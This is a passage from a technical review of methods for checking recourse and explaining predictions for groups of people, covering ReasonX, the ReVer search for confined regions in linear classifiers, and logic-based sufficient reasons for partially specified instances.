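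A limit on the possible changes makes the difference between members more serious. Let x2 rise by at most 1, so that CE.x2 ≤ F.x2 + 1. The query for the group now contains

0 ≤ F.x2 < 3,  CE.x2 ≥ 3,  CE.x2 ≤ F.x2 + 1

To project onto the applicant, ReasonX must eliminate CE.x2. The standard method, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, pairs each lower bound on the variable being eliminated with each upper bound. Here the lower bound is 3 and the upper bound is F.x2 + 1, and a value between them exists exactly when 3 ≤ F.x2 + 1. The projection is therefore F.x1 = 2 and 2 ≤ F.x2 < 3. Members who satisfy these constraints have recourse, and those with x2 below 2 have none.

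Projecting the same theory onto the contrastive instance would give 3 ≤ CE.x2 < 4, but would not show that applicants in two-thirds of the interval cannot obtain a loan. Minimising the distance would again return ε. An analyst who wants to know who can obtain a loan has to project onto the applicants.

Some member of the group has recourse exactly when this projection has a solution. Every member has recourse when the projection covers the whole refused part of the group. To check this, one would subtract the projection from the refused part and see whether anything remains, but the algebra cannot subtract because it has no complement operator. In the example, the user can do it by hand by adding F.x2 < 2 to the query for refused applicants. The resulting range, 0 ≤ F.x2 < 2, has solutions, so not every member has recourse.

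The work by hand grows quickly with the number of answers. Someone without recourse must fall outside every answer, which means breaking at least one inequality in each. For ten answers with three inequalities each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to choose one inequality to break from every answer. State and colleagues had listed a test of entailment (whether one constraint follows from another) among the operations of their logic programming system. That test would settle the case of a single answer, but the 2026 algebra doesn't include it.

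Claims about predictions are easier to check than claims about recourse, because no set of paths in the tree describes the people who lack recourse. To check that the lender refuses everyone with x1 = 2 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 2, the user searches for a member of that group whom the lender approves, and finds none. The tree's approving paths already describe everyone the lender doesn't refuse, so the user doesn't have to construct a complement.

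For a bounded group with continuous features, an analyst can sometimes show that every member has recourse by querying each corner of the group as a separate instance. If every corner can reach the same approving leaf under linear limits on change, so can every other member. Each member is a weighted average of the corners, and the same weighted average of the corners' targets lies in the leaf and respects the limits. This argument fails if the corners reach different leaves. Suppose a lender approves scores below 0 and scores of 10 or more, and applicants can change their score by at most 2. In a group with scores from 1 to 9, the applicants at 1 and 9 have recourse, but an applicant at 5 has none.

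### What "no answer" establishes

If x2 lies between 0 and 1 and can rise by at most 1, nobody in the group can raise it above 2. The inequalities contradict one another, *sat* discards the only conjunction, and ReasonX returns "No answer". This one query shows that no permitted change leads to approval for any of the group's infinitely many members, so none of them has recourse.

The conclusion holds only if the tree is the lender's actual model and the query includes every leaf. A confidence threshold can exclude some leaves. In a demonstration on artificial data with two features, State and colleagues fix the first feature and get no answer, but they had asked only for contrastive leaves with a confidence of at least 0.8. The result alone does not rule out a leaf that predicts the other class with a confidence of 0.7. With two classes, the predicted class always has a confidence of at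 least 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 excludes no leaves.

The user should also run the query for the refused part first, because an empty group yields "No answer" too. Minimisation is best left out of the query, since *relax* could remove a solution that lies within ε of a boundary. Exact arithmetic is another condition. The supplement to the 2026 paper assumes a solver without rounding errors, but one printed result is 1003.99999 where the tree's threshold is 1004.

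Leaving out a constraint can invalidate a positive result but not a negative one. Suppose the user forgets that applicants cannot change their birthplace, and the query still finds no recourse. Adding that constraint could only remove options, so the result stands. The same is true if the constraints fail to exclude impossible people. A positive result may be wrong, however, because the one pair that ReasonX found might contain an impossible person or an impossible change. A mistake in the description can invalidate a negative result only if it forbids a change that people can make or defines the group too narrowly.

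### Groups in the demonstrations

In the artificial example, State and colleagues describe a group whose first feature is 1100 and whose second is bounded, with a minimum of 161. The tree assigns the whole group to class 0. Class 1 has two regions, one with the first feature above 466 and at most 1004, and the other with the first feature at most 1043.5 and the second at most −55.5. ReasonX minimises the distance to each region separately and returns a line and a point.

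The line belongs to the first region. Every member can reach it by lowering the first feature from 1100 to 1004 and leaving the second unchanged, so each member has a different nearest target but the minimum distance is the same for all of them. The point is the corner of the second region, at (1043.5, −55.5). It is the nearest target for every member, but the distance to it varies. The minimum that ReasonX finds applies only to the member whose second feature is 161, and all other members are farther away.

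The demonstration on Adult Income also includes a query about a group. The person's age is at most 19, and the contrastive instance must have the same age. ReasonX returns a capital gain of 5119.01, together with CE.age = F.age and an age of at most 19. The answer covers every age in the description, so here a user can easily see that each member has recourse in the model. However, the approving rule also caps capital gain at 5316.5, so a 19-year-old with a capital gain of 6,000 would not satisfy it.

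That example also shows why the nearest change isn't always the easiest. ReasonX rescales each feature so that its full range counts as 1. Capital gains in the data run so high that a gain of $5,119 counts as about 0.05, while one more level of education counts as about 0.07. The capital gain is therefore the nearer change. State and colleagues acknowledge that a small distance may not mean an easy change, and say the choice of distance should depend on the application.

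### Comparing two versions of a model

Recourse also depends on the model staying the same until the person has acted on the advice. Suppose the lender adopts a new tree that refuses everyone with x1 + x2 < 6. A query can require that both trees approve the contrastive instance, which for x1 = 2 means x2 ≥ 4. The new tree refuses applicants with x1 = 2 who followed the old advice and stopped at an x2 between 3 and 4, though the old tree would have approved them.

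State and colleagues tried this on Adult Income. They split the data in half, as if one half had arrived later, and trained a decision tree of depth three on each half. They then took a 61-year-old man whom both trees place in the lower income class, fixed his race, sex and type of employer, and did not allow his age or education to decrease. In both trees, only a higher capital gain would then change the prediction.

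| | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|
| Lower range of capital gains that works | above 5095.5, up to 5316.5 | above 5119.0, up to 5316.5 |
| Upper range that works | above 7055.5 | above 7073.5 |
| Nearest examples | 5095.51 and 7055.51 | 5119.01 and 7073.51 |

When they passed the first tree's answers to the query for the second, the common ranges were those of the second tree. Gains between 5095.5 and 5119.0 no longer work, and neither do gains between 7055.5 and 7073.5, though the paper doesn't mention the latter. The nearest examples for the first tree both fall inside these lost ranges. Minimisation places a person just past the boundary, where a small shift in the boundary reverses the decision. The region itself is more useful to that person because it shows how much room there is for a safety margin. But ReasonX can compare only models the user supplies, and it offers no guarantee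 about later ones.

### Testing a model for dependence on sensitive features

If changing only a person's sex or age reverses a prediction, that is a first sign of discrimination worth investigating. State and colleagues tested this for 1,000 people in Adult Income. They held all other features fixed and counted how often ReasonX found a contrastive rule, both for a decision tree and for a surrogate of XGBoost, a model that combines many small trees.

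| Features allowed to change | Tree, depth 3 | Tree, depth 4 | Tree, depth 5 | XGBoost surrogate, depth 3 | XGBoost surrogate, depth 4 | XGBoost surrogate, depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4.3% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 5.1% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| Race | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sex | 0% | 11.5% | 12.0% | 6.9% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| Age and sex | 4.3% | 16.5% | 17.5% | 13.2% | 10.3% | 10.1% |

The paper concludes that the XGBoost model appears less affected by this form of bias. The figures agree at depths 4 and 5, but at depth 3 the surrogate has the higher percentage for age, sex and the two together, so the ranking depends on tree depth. The test also doesn't cover proxies, such as an occupation that mostly women hold.

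A single under-specified query could supplement the 1,000 separate ones. It would leave every feature of the applicant open and require the contrastive instance to match the applicant on everything except race. If the query had no solution, changing race alone could not reverse the tree's decision for anyone, whether or not they are in the data. The separate queries would still be needed to measure how often changing race reverses the decision for people in the data.

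### When the tree is a surrogate

For other kinds of model, ReasonX needs a surrogate tree. A *global* surrogate approximates the model everywhere, and a *local* one only near a single fully specified instance. Either way, the algebra's results are exact only for the surrogate, so one must check how well they hold for the original model.

For a contrastive region, ReasonX estimates fidelity by drawing 10,000 points evenly from the region and counting how often the original model makes the predicted decision. In one test, the surrogate of an XGBoost model agreed with it on 92.1% of held-out data. For a 41-year-old man placed in the higher income class, the contrastive rule for the lower class mainly capped capital gains and capital losses, and the estimated fidelity within that region was 99.82%. Fidelity can also be much lower within a region than overall if the region lies where the two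 models disagree.

This procedure requires every continuous feature to have finite bounds and every nominal or ordinal feature to have a fixed value. Otherwise, ReasonX marks the fidelity as not available. Counting or sampling evenly across mixed features is computationally intractable in general. For the 41-year-old, State and colleagues had to cap age at 90, limit working hours to between 1 and 99, and fix the level of education. In South German Credit, another of their datasets, 17 of the 20 features are ordinal, so an estimate would apply to only one combination of those features' values.

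The estimate can also depend heavily on bounds the user chose for convenience. Say the lender's true model is opaque and a surrogate tree gives the region x1 = 2, x2 ≥ 3, but the true model refuses applicants up to x2 = 3.2. If the user caps x2 at 10, the models disagree on 0.2 out of 7 units and the fidelity is 97.1%. If the user caps it at 100, the fidelity rises to 99.8%. With either cap, the lender refuses an applicant who follows the minimal advice and raises x2 to 3. ReasonX computes fidelity at a single point by checking the original model there, so a user who asks for the fidelity of the minimal example would discover the failure. T-CREx has the same weakness because its accuracy figures are averages over a box, though it averages over realistic data.

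Uniform sampling ignores correlations between features. The 41-year-old and his nearest contrastive example both have no capital losses, but a point drawn uniformly between 0 and 1805 almost never has a loss of exactly zero, so the 99.82% describes people unlike him. State and colleagues chose this approach because it needs no extra data and because a dataset may contain too few people in a small region to support an estimate. Both reasons are fair, but the result is a share of the region's volume, not of applicants.

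"No answer" is a harder problem because there is no contrastive region to sample, so ReasonX has no fidelity to report. The original model may still approve people in places where the surrogate has no approving leaf. An auditor could change group members' data in various permitted ways, submit the results to the original model, and see whether it approves any. But this would again be a search through individual points, and it could miss approvals at points the auditor didn't test.

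Minimisation also restricts the answers, even when the tree is the real model. Minimising over integer variables is computationally hard, so the implementation assigns them particular values, and every minimal answer has fixed nominal and ordinal features. If a group leaves education open, the nearest pair still has one specific level of education. People with other levels may also have recourse, and may be no further from the boundary.

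### Tests on five datasets

State and colleagues ran ReasonX on 100 fully specified instances from each of five datasets about income and credit, with no limits on how the instances could change. All the trees had a depth of 3. The table shows the percentage of instances for which ReasonX found at least one contrastive rule, next to the accuracy of the tree or the fidelity of the surrogate.

| Dataset | Tree as the model: accuracy / answered | Global surrogate: fidelity / answered | Local surrogate: fidelity / answered |
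|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 80.2 / 82 | 92.1 / 93 | 94.6 / 100 |
| South German Credit | 73.3 / 76 | 76.7 / 77 | 95.2 / 65 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 93.6 / 95 | 98.3 / 99 | 87.4 / 100 |
| Default of Credit Card Clients | 78.0 / 74 | 92.1 / 92 | 99.4 / 96 |
| Australian Credit Approval | 84.5 / 83 | 90.5 / 90 | 99.1 / 80 |

With no limits on change, a person can move to any leaf, so a missing answer never means that recourse is impossible. In the first two columns, answers are missing mostly because the query required the tree to give the person's true class (or the original model's prediction) and the tree gave the other one, so the query had no factual side. For local surrogates, the usual cause is a neighbourhood too narrow to include any points from the other class. This happened for up to 35 of the 100 people in South German Credit, despite a fidelity of 95.2%.

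For fully specified instances, minimising the sum of the changes always gave a single point. ReasonX also offers a distance that counts only the largest change. With that distance, the nearest examples could form regions of up to nine dimensions, because the other features can change by any amount up to the largest change.

The paper also uses an XGBoost model on Adult Income to compare ReasonX with DiCE, a tool that generates several contrastive examples for one instance. Without limits on change, the average distance to the nearest example was between 0.82 and 1.04 for DiCE and between 0.047 and 0.065 for ReasonX, depending on the settings. DiCE returned examples every time, while ReasonX did so 96% of the time. When race and sex could not change, ReasonX took between 0.05 and 0.26 seconds per person, and DiCE took between 1.0 and 1.7.

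The gap in distance probably has two causes. First, DiCE doesn't reliably find the nearest example. Its distances became shorter when race and sex could not change, which couldn't happen with an exact minimiser, because a constraint can only remove options. Second, ReasonX minimises distance exactly, but over the surrogate. Its examples lie right next to the surrogate's boundary, where the surrogate is most likely to disagree with XGBoost, and the comparison doesn't report how many of them XGBoost puts in the other class. Some of ReasonX's advantage may therefore come from examples that don't change XGBoost's decision.

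ReasonX's factual rules were compared with those from Anchors, which searches for a short rule that nearly always preserves a model's prediction. With a minimum confidence of 0.95 and a surrogate of depth 3, ReasonX's rules had a precision of 97.9% and covered 69.4% of the data on average, compared with 93.0% and 17.4% for Anchors. But ReasonX returned answers for only 70 of the 100 people, presumably the easier ones, while Anchors returned answers for all of them.

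A fairer comparison uses the surrogate of depth 5 with a minimum of 0.80, where ReasonX returned answers for 92 people, with a precision of 96.7% and a coverage of 51.1%. Counting the other eight as zero would lower the averages to 89% and 47%. Anchors had 88.7% and 23.4% with the same minimum, so the missing answers don't explain ReasonX's advantage in coverage. ReasonX's rules were longer, with about four conditions instead of fewer than two. It was also roughly 20 to 30 times as fast, not counting the time to train the surrogate.

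None of these tests used an under-specified instance. State and colleagues demonstrate group queries through examples, but they did not measure how often such queries succeed, how long they take or how many answers they return. The running times for individuals are a poor guide to those for groups. ReasonX combines each path that fits the instance with each contrastive path. A fully specified applicant fits only one path, but a loosely described group may fit every refusing path. In a full tree of depth 10 with equal numbers of refusing and approving leaves, the group could require up to 512 × 512 = 262,144 combinations instead of 512. Even for individuals, the time grew steeply with depth, and adding limits on change hardly reduced it.

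The tool has also had no user study. Writing the constraints takes some skill, and State and colleagues leave open how easily people can express what they know in this form and how well they understand the answers.

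## Confined regions: finding groups in which nobody has recourse

ReasonX can prove that nobody in a group has recourse, but the user must first specify the group. An auditor who has no reason to suspect a problem among, say, young applicants with several dependants will never run that query. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) presents ReVer (for "region verification"), a method that takes a model and the limits on what people can change, and searches for groups in which nobody has recourse. The paper cites a British model for allocating donated livers that ruled out every young patient, however ill.

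### Checking one person at a time

ReVer works on linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and approve anyone whose total reaches a threshold. The lender's rule is an example, with both weights equal to 1 and a threshold of 5.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, proved that a linear classifier gives everyone recourse if people can change at least one feature with a non-zero weight by any amount in either direction. If x2 has no ceiling, for instance, a refused applicant can always raise it until the total is high enough. So when a linear classifier leaves someone without recourse, limits on what that person can change must be part of the reason.

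They also showed that one unchangeable feature can leave an applicant without recourse. Suppose a model gives one point for each of ten yes-or-no features that applicants can change, subtracts two points for a feature they cannot change, and requires ten points for approval. An applicant with the unchangeable feature can reach at most eight points.

Limits on change define a person's *action set* A(x), the set of changes a that the person can make. Adding each of these changes to the person's current features gives the *reachable set*:

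R(x) = { x + a : a ∈ A(x) }

A person has a *fixed prediction* if the model refuses every point in R(x). If the lender's applicants again cannot change x1 and can raise x2 by at most 1, someone at (2, 1) can get no further than (2, 2), which the model also refuses, so they have a fixed prediction.

Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, based an audit on this definition. They construct a person's reachable set and run the model on the points in it. The audit needs only the model's outputs, so it works for any kind of model. An auditor can also reuse the same reachable sets for other models. Constructing a whole set may take a long time, so the auditor can start with part of it. If the model approves any point in that part, the person has recourse. If it approves none, the audit abstains and flags the person, and the auditor then constructs the full set.

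The answer is reliable for each person the auditor checks but, as with any list of data points, it doesn't extend to anyone else.

### Confined and responsive regions

Lawless and colleagues call a region *confined* if everyone in it has a fixed prediction (the "no member" reading of group recourse) and *responsive* if everyone in it has recourse (the "every member" reading). A region with both kinds of people is neither. Applicants the model already approves count as having recourse, as long as doing nothing is in their action set, so a confined region contains only people the model refuses.

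An audit of individual points can make two kinds of error. It may report that a region is responsive when someone in it has a fixed prediction, which the paper calls a *blindspot*, or that a region is confined when someone in it has recourse, which the paper calls a *loophole*. For a lender, blindspots are more worrying because they hide people who can never get a loan. A platform that wants to detect bots would like their classification to be fixed, so it worries more about loopholes, which mean that some bot could escape detection by changing its profile.

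### How ReVer searches for a box

ReVer describes a confined region as a *box*, which has a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each feature. The bounds are unknowns in an optimisation problem, and the solver chooses them to make the box as large as possible. If feature j runs from L_j to U_j in the region under audit, the size of the box is

Σ_j (u_j − l_j) / (U_j − L_j)

The condition that no action by anyone in the box leads to approval is difficult to handle because a solver can't check infinitely many people and actions one by one. The condition holds exactly when no x and a exist such that x is in the box, a is in A(x), and the model approves x + a. "No answer" in ReasonX likewise means that a set of constraints has no solution.

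When all the variables are continuous and the constraints are linear, Farkas' lemma gives a short proof that no solution exists. The inequalities contradict one another exactly when some non-negative multiples of them add up to an obvious falsehood such as 0 ≤ −1. The solver therefore needs to find only one list of multipliers, one for each inequality, and this list covers everyone in the box.

The lender's case is small enough to work through. With x1 unchangeable and x2 able to rise by at most 1, an applicant in the box with recourse would have to satisfy

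x1 ≤ u1

x2 ≤ u2

a ≤ 1

−x1 − x2 − a ≤ −5

The last line is the approval condition x1 + x2 + a ≥ 5 with its signs reversed. Adding the four lines cancels every variable on the left and leaves 0 ≤ u1 + u2 − 4. This inequality is false whenever u1 + u2 < 4, so every such box is confined. If u1 + u2 is 4 or more, the applicant at the upper corner can reach 5, so the box is not confined.

To get exactly 0 ≤ −1, each line needs the same multiplier y, with y(u1 + u2 − 4) = −1. Both y and the bounds are unknown, so the equation contains products of unknowns, which makes the search a *mixed-integer quadratically constrained program*. Such a program is generally harder to solve than one with only linear constraints. "Mixed-integer" refers to the bounds, which ReVer restricts to whole numbers to avoid rounding errors. A user who needs decimals can rescale a feature first.

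If the solver proves that no confined box exists, the whole region is responsive, because any person with a fixed prediction would be a confined box on their own. The lower and upper bounds of that box would be equal for every feature. For continuous features, this argument covers only values at the chosen precision.

### Features that come in whole units

Farkas' lemma doesn't apply directly to features that take only whole-number values. The constraints might have a solution in which an applicant acquires half a degree, which no real applicant could do. One remedy is to go through every combination of values these features can take and find a separate list of multipliers for each. One of the paper's datasets has 42 yes-or-no features, which would give more than four trillion combinations.

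Lawless and colleagues prove that this is unnecessary for three common kinds of constraint:

- at most K of a set of features can apply, as when a person has only one marital status;
- one feature cannot exceed another;
- a feature has whole-number bounds.

The theorem requires that no feature appear in more than one "at most K" constraint, and that the comparisons between features neither link features from those constraints nor form a cycle. Under these conditions, the corners of the set of possible people and actions all have whole-number coordinates. Any fractional solution is a weighted average of corners, and its score is the same weighted average of their scores. If the model approves the fractional solution, at least one corner scores as high, and this corner represents a real person making a real change.

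The theorem does not apply directly to some other constraints. In the dataset with 42 yes-or-no features, two constraints each link a missed-payment feature to a change of three or five years in the length of a person's credit history. Fixing those two features at 0 or 1 makes the theorem apply again, but requires four lists of multipliers instead of one. The same approach covers if-then rules, such as a rule that people without a job work zero hours a week.

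A user can also ignore the theorem's conditions and treat every feature as continuous. Any confined box that ReVer finds is still confined, since allowing fractional changes only gives people more options. But if it finds none, the region may still contain people with fixed predictions. In the paper's example, switching a yes-or-no feature x1 from 0 to 1 lowers x2 by 10, and the model approves anyone with x1 of at least 0.5. Applicants with x1 = 0 and x2 between 5 and 9 could get approval by raising x1 by half, which is impossible, while raising it by 1 would push x2 below its minimum of 0. (The paper also includes applicants with x2 = 10, but they can make the change.)

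The restriction to linear classifiers still allows logistic regression, as well as rule sets and decision lists, which can be written in linear form. ReVer could in principle handle any model that linear constraints over continuous and whole-number variables can represent, but Lawless and colleagues expect the problem to become intractable for collections of trees. A single tree would need separate multipliers for each approving leaf, while a collection would need them for each combination of leaves that leads to approval, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

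### What boxes describe badly

Suppose the lender's features are whole numbers from 0 to 10. Ten applicants then have fixed predictions, and the single linear constraint x1 + x2 ≤ 3 describes exactly those ten. Covering them with boxes that exclude everyone with recourse takes at least four boxes, because any box that contains two of the applicants (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0) also contains someone whose features total at least 4, who has recourse.

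The largest box doesn't necessarily contain the most applicants. The box with x1 from 0 to 1 and x2 from 0 to 2 contains six of the ten applicants, and the box with x1 from 0 to 3 and x2 = 0 contains four. Both have a size of 0.3, because the measure adds the ranges instead of multiplying them.

To find more than one box, ReVer excludes those it has already found and searches again. Lawless and colleagues ran up to 100 searches on each of three datasets, and every dataset had at least 100 confined boxes. They conclude that fixed predictions arise in complex ways from features that people cannot change. That may be true, but the lender's example shows that a simple rule with a slanted boundary can also produce many boxes. Lawless and colleagues acknowledge that boxes have limited expressive power and suggest trying richer shapes. The boxes still provide a minimum for the share of possible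 inputs with fixed predictions, which a developer can use to compare models.

### How often point-by-point audits fail

The experiments used two credit datasets, HELOC (home equity loans) and Give Me Some Credit, and a dataset for detecting Twitter bots. Lawless and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on half of each dataset. They defined groups by features that people cannot change, such as age or number of dependants, and kept those with at least five people in that half.

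The paper compares ReVer with three audits of individual points. The first checks everyone in the group who appeared in the training data, the second checks 100 points drawn at random from the region, and the third checks only the points with the highest and lowest scores. The table converts the paper's percentages of regions into counts.

| | HELOC | Give Me Some Credit | Twitter bots |
|---|---|---|---|
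| Regions audited | 155 | 715 | 20 |
| Regions containing a fixed prediction | 71 | 285 | 15 |
| Missed by checking the training data | 58 | 86 | 3 |
| Missed by checking 100 random points | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed by checking the extreme scores | 26 | 20 | 0 |
| ReVer's average time per region | 4.67 s | 0.13 s | 0.07 s |

On HELOC, the audit of the training data missed more than four-fifths of the regions in which someone could have a fixed prediction. Checking the extreme scores can fail because recourse depends on how much a person can change their features as well as on their score. Someone with a middling score may be able to change less than the person with the lowest score.

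Random sampling did much better than the paper's discussion suggests. According to the text, all the point-by-point audits produced blindspots, in between 2.8% and 37.4% of regions, but the results show none for random sampling on two of the three datasets. This makes sense if fixed predictions fill a substantial part of a region. A sample of 100 random points would miss them all only 0.6% of the time if they made up 5% of the possible points, but 37% of the time if they made up 1%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable quick check for common problems, but not for rare ones.

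ReVer also found that 131 of the 715 groups in Give Me Some Credit are confined, meaning that no possible member has recourse. In the Twitter data, each of the other audits reported five confined groups, but only one of the five was confined. The other four contained possible accounts that could change their classification.

The running times were measured on a personal computer with a commercial solver. ReVer was faster than checking 100 random points on two datasets and about six times slower on HELOC. Its running time depends on the number of features and constraints and doesn't increase with the number of people in the data.

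### Regions with few or no real people

ReVer's results also cover people who have never applied, so one objection is that nobody may ever fit a confined region's description. The experiments give this objection some support. Of the 58 HELOC regions that the training-data audit missed, only three contained a person with a fixed prediction in the held-out half of the data. The same was true of 22 of the 86 missed regions for Give Me Some Credit and all three for the Twitter data.

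Lawless and colleagues reply that a small test set is unlikely to include rare cases, and that a deployed model usually makes decisions about many more people. They also simulated a change in the population by selecting training data that favoured people with high scores. On all three datasets, the audit of the training data then missed more regions containing real people with fixed predictions.

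This is a good answer for rare people, but not for impossible people whom the constraints fail to exclude. Some of the many blindspots on HELOC may be such cases. Impossible people don't invalidate a certificate that a region is responsive, because a proof that covers them also covers the real people in the region.

A box might contain no possible input. For example, one feature in Give Me Some Credit records whether monthly income is at least 3,000 and another whether it is at least 5,000. A box that sets the 5,000 feature to "yes" and the 3,000 feature to "no" is empty, so it trivially counts as confined. The optimisation problem as printed doesn't exclude empty boxes. ReVer's code presumably does, since otherwise it could not have certified any region with these features as responsive.

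### The choice of action set

Every result also depends on the stated limits on change. As with ReasonX, a proof that nobody has recourse can fail if one of those limits rules out a change that people can make. Lawless and colleagues therefore aim to use only *inherent* limits, which apply to everyone, such as the rule that someone with at least seven accounts also has at least five. If an action set contains only limits that nobody could dispute, a person who has no recourse under it has none in reality.

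Limits on how features can change are hard to specify correctly, and the paper's own lists contain conflicts. For Give Me Some Credit, the limits on single features allow a person's real-estate loans only to increase, but the joint limits allow them only to decrease. If the code applies both, nobody can change these features, and an applicant who could get approval by paying off a loan would count as having a fixed prediction. Several HELOC features have the same conflict. The comparison between the audits would still be valid if they all used the same limits, but the number of confined groups might be wrong.

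The action sets for Give Me Some Credit treat age as unchangeable, although applicants get older. This assumes a period short enough for ageing not to matter. A user who cares about the longer term would have to let age increase.

The demonstration on criminal sentencing largely avoids these disputes. Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument adds up points to predict whether an offender will reoffend, and classes anyone with fewer than five points as low risk. Lawless and colleagues held age and gender fixed and let all 29 other features change, including past convictions, as long as the result was logically consistent. Nobody can erase a conviction, so this action set is deliberately too permissive. ReVer still found two confined regions. One was men aged 21 to 25, whom the instrument never classes as low risk, whatever their criminal record.

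The audit required only the published scoring rules, not data on offenders. Lawless and colleagues leave it to the people responsible for sentencing to decide whether this use of age and gender is acceptable. Because all the other features were free to change, the result shows not only a lack of recourse but also that being male and aged 21 to 25 determines the prediction whatever the other features are, much as a sufficient reason does for a single person.

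## Logic-based explanations when some features are unspecified

The finding about men aged 21 to 25 is a guarantee that two facts about a person determine the prediction, whatever his other features are. Researchers in formal, or logic-based, explainable AI look for such guarantees by translating a model into logic or constraints and proving statements about every possible input. Most of this work explains fully specified instances. Béjar and colleagues extended it to instances in which some features have no value.

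### Sufficient reasons and contrastive feature sets

The term "sufficient reason" comes from *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020). In one of the paper's examples, a reason why a classifier admitted an applicant called Susan is that she passed the entrance exam and has a high grade average. Other papers call a sufficient reason an abductive explanation.

Let v be a fully specified instance and c the class that the model κ gives it. A set X of features is *sufficient* if

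for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X, then κ(x) = c

A *sufficient reason* is a sufficient set that loses its guarantee if any feature is removed. It need not be the smallest such set, since the same instance can have one sufficient reason with two features and another with five.

A *contrastive feature set* is a minimal set Y of features which, if freed, allows the prediction to change:

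for some input x: xᵢ = vᵢ for every i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c

Suppose the lender's two features run from 0 to 10, and an approved applicant has x1 = 6 and x2 = 3. The value x1 = 6 puts the total above 5 whatever x2 is, so {x1} is a sufficient reason. For a refused applicant at (2, 2), neither value alone guarantees refusal, because the other feature could be as high as 10. The only sufficient reason is {x1, x2}, and the contrastive feature sets are {x1} and {x2}, since changing either feature alone can lead to approval.

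A sufficient reason for one person's decision also applies to everyone else who satisfies it. Everyone with x1 = 6 gets approval, including people who have never applied. However, only the class is guaranteed. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that two instances that satisfy the same explanation can get the same class with very different confidence.

### How the two kinds of explanation determine each other

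A sufficient reason and a contrastive feature set for the same instance always share a feature. If they didn't, freeing the contrastive set would leave the whole sufficient reason fixed, and the prediction could not change. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves a stronger result, based on Reiter's work on diagnosing faults in the 1980s. Each sufficient reason is a *minimal hitting set* of the contrastive feature sets, which means that it contains at least one feature from each of them and would no longer do so if any feature were removed. Each contrastive feature set is likewise a minimal hitting set of the sufficient reasons. The complete list of one kind is therefore enough to work out the other.

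The paper's own example shows why this is a useful check. A decision tree predicts whether someone will read or skip an online post. It predicts "skip" for long posts, and "read" for short ones if the thread is new or the author is known. The instance is a short post by a known author in a new thread. Changing the length alone can change the prediction, as can changing both the thread and the author, so the contrastive feature sets are {length} and {thread, author}. Their minimal hitting sets are {length, thread} and {length, author}. The paper gives the first as the only sufficient reason, but the second is also one, because the tree predicts "read" for every short post by a known author.

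### Predictions that are sets of classes

For a partial instance z, the prediction is the set T of classes the model assigns to its completions. The method finds T by checking once per class whether the model assigns that class to at least one completion, so it doesn't have to go through all the completions, of which there may be infinitely many.

With S for the features that have values in z, the two definitions change only slightly. A set X of features from S is sufficient if

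for every input x: if xᵢ = zᵢ for every i in X, then κ(x) is in T

and a set Y of features from S is contrastive if

for some input x: xᵢ = zᵢ for every i in S but outside Y, and κ(x) is not in T

As before, sufficient reasons and contrastive feature sets are the minimal sets with these properties. The features outside S stay free in both definitions.

The dengue tree has six features and four classes: dengue probable, dengue likely, non-dengue likely and non-dengue probable. Béjar and colleagues consider a patient with these measurements:

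| Feature | Patient's value | Thresholds in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Haematocrit (share of red cells in the blood) | 35.0 | 41.2 |
| Lymphocytes | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Neutrophils | unspecified | 4.9 |
| Platelets | 100 | 143 and 193 |
| Temperature | unspecified | 37.4 |
| White blood cells | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Depending on the missing values, the tree predicts that dengue is either likely or probable, so T = {likely, probable}. There are two sufficient reasons, {platelets, white cells} and {haematocrit, platelets}, and either pair guarantees that the prediction stays within T. The contrastive feature sets are {platelets} and {haematocrit, white cells}. Lymphocytes appear in none of these four sets, so the patient's lymphocyte count plays no part in keeping the prediction within T.

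If the patient's temperature turns out to be 36.3, T shrinks to {likely}. A doctor who only wants to know why the tree suspects dengue at all can still ask for an explanation of {likely, probable}. T can therefore come from the model or the user, but a set chosen by the user must include every class the model can assign to a completion. Otherwise the known values don't guarantee that the prediction falls in the set, so there is no guarantee to explain.

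### Dropping one feature at a time

To find a sufficient reason, the algorithm starts with all the specified features and goes through them one at a time, dropping each one if the remaining features still guarantee T. The steps for the dengue patient are as follows.

| Feature tested | Features that would remain | Do they guarantee T? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haematocrit | lymphocytes, platelets, white cells | yes | drop |
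| Lymphocytes | platelets, white cells | yes | drop |
| Platelets | white cells | no | keep |
| White cells | platelets | no | keep |

The result is {platelets, white cells}. In the reverse order, the algorithm drops white cells first and finds {haematocrit, platelets}.

One pass is enough because adding a feature to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. If the algorithm has to keep a feature at one step, that feature will still be necessary after the algorithm drops others. With m specified features, the algorithm makes m checks instead of searching through 2ᵐ subsets.

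The same procedure finds a contrastive feature set when given a different test. The algorithm starts with all the specified features free, then tries fixing each one in turn and keeps it fixed if the prediction can still fall outside T. Testing platelets first gives {haematocrit, white cells}, while both orders that Béjar and colleagues trace give {platelets}.

Unspecified features don't make the problem harder, because the ordinary algorithm already frees features as it runs. Each check looks for an input that agrees with the fixed values and gets a class outside T. The extension starts with only the specified features fixed, instead of all of them, and tests whether the class is in T instead of whether it equals c. Béjar and colleagues prove that the complexity stays the same for every family of classifiers.

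For decision trees, the check is whether the path to any leaf with a class outside T is compatible with the fixed values. The explainer in their experiments does this in time polynomial in the size of the tree, and they describe its running times as negligible. For harder families of models, a check on a partial instance is as hard as a check on a full one.

Finding all the explanations takes longer, since their number can grow exponentially with the number of features. Béjar and colleagues adapt an existing method that uses a solver for logical formulas. The solver divides the specified features into fixed and free ones. If the prediction can leave T, the algorithm shrinks the free part to a contrastive feature set. If not, it shrinks the fixed part to a sufficient reason. It then rules out divisions that would lead to the same explanation and runs the solver again. For the dengue patient,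 it finds all four explanations in four rounds, and a fifth call to the solver shows that no others exist.

### From the partial instance to its members

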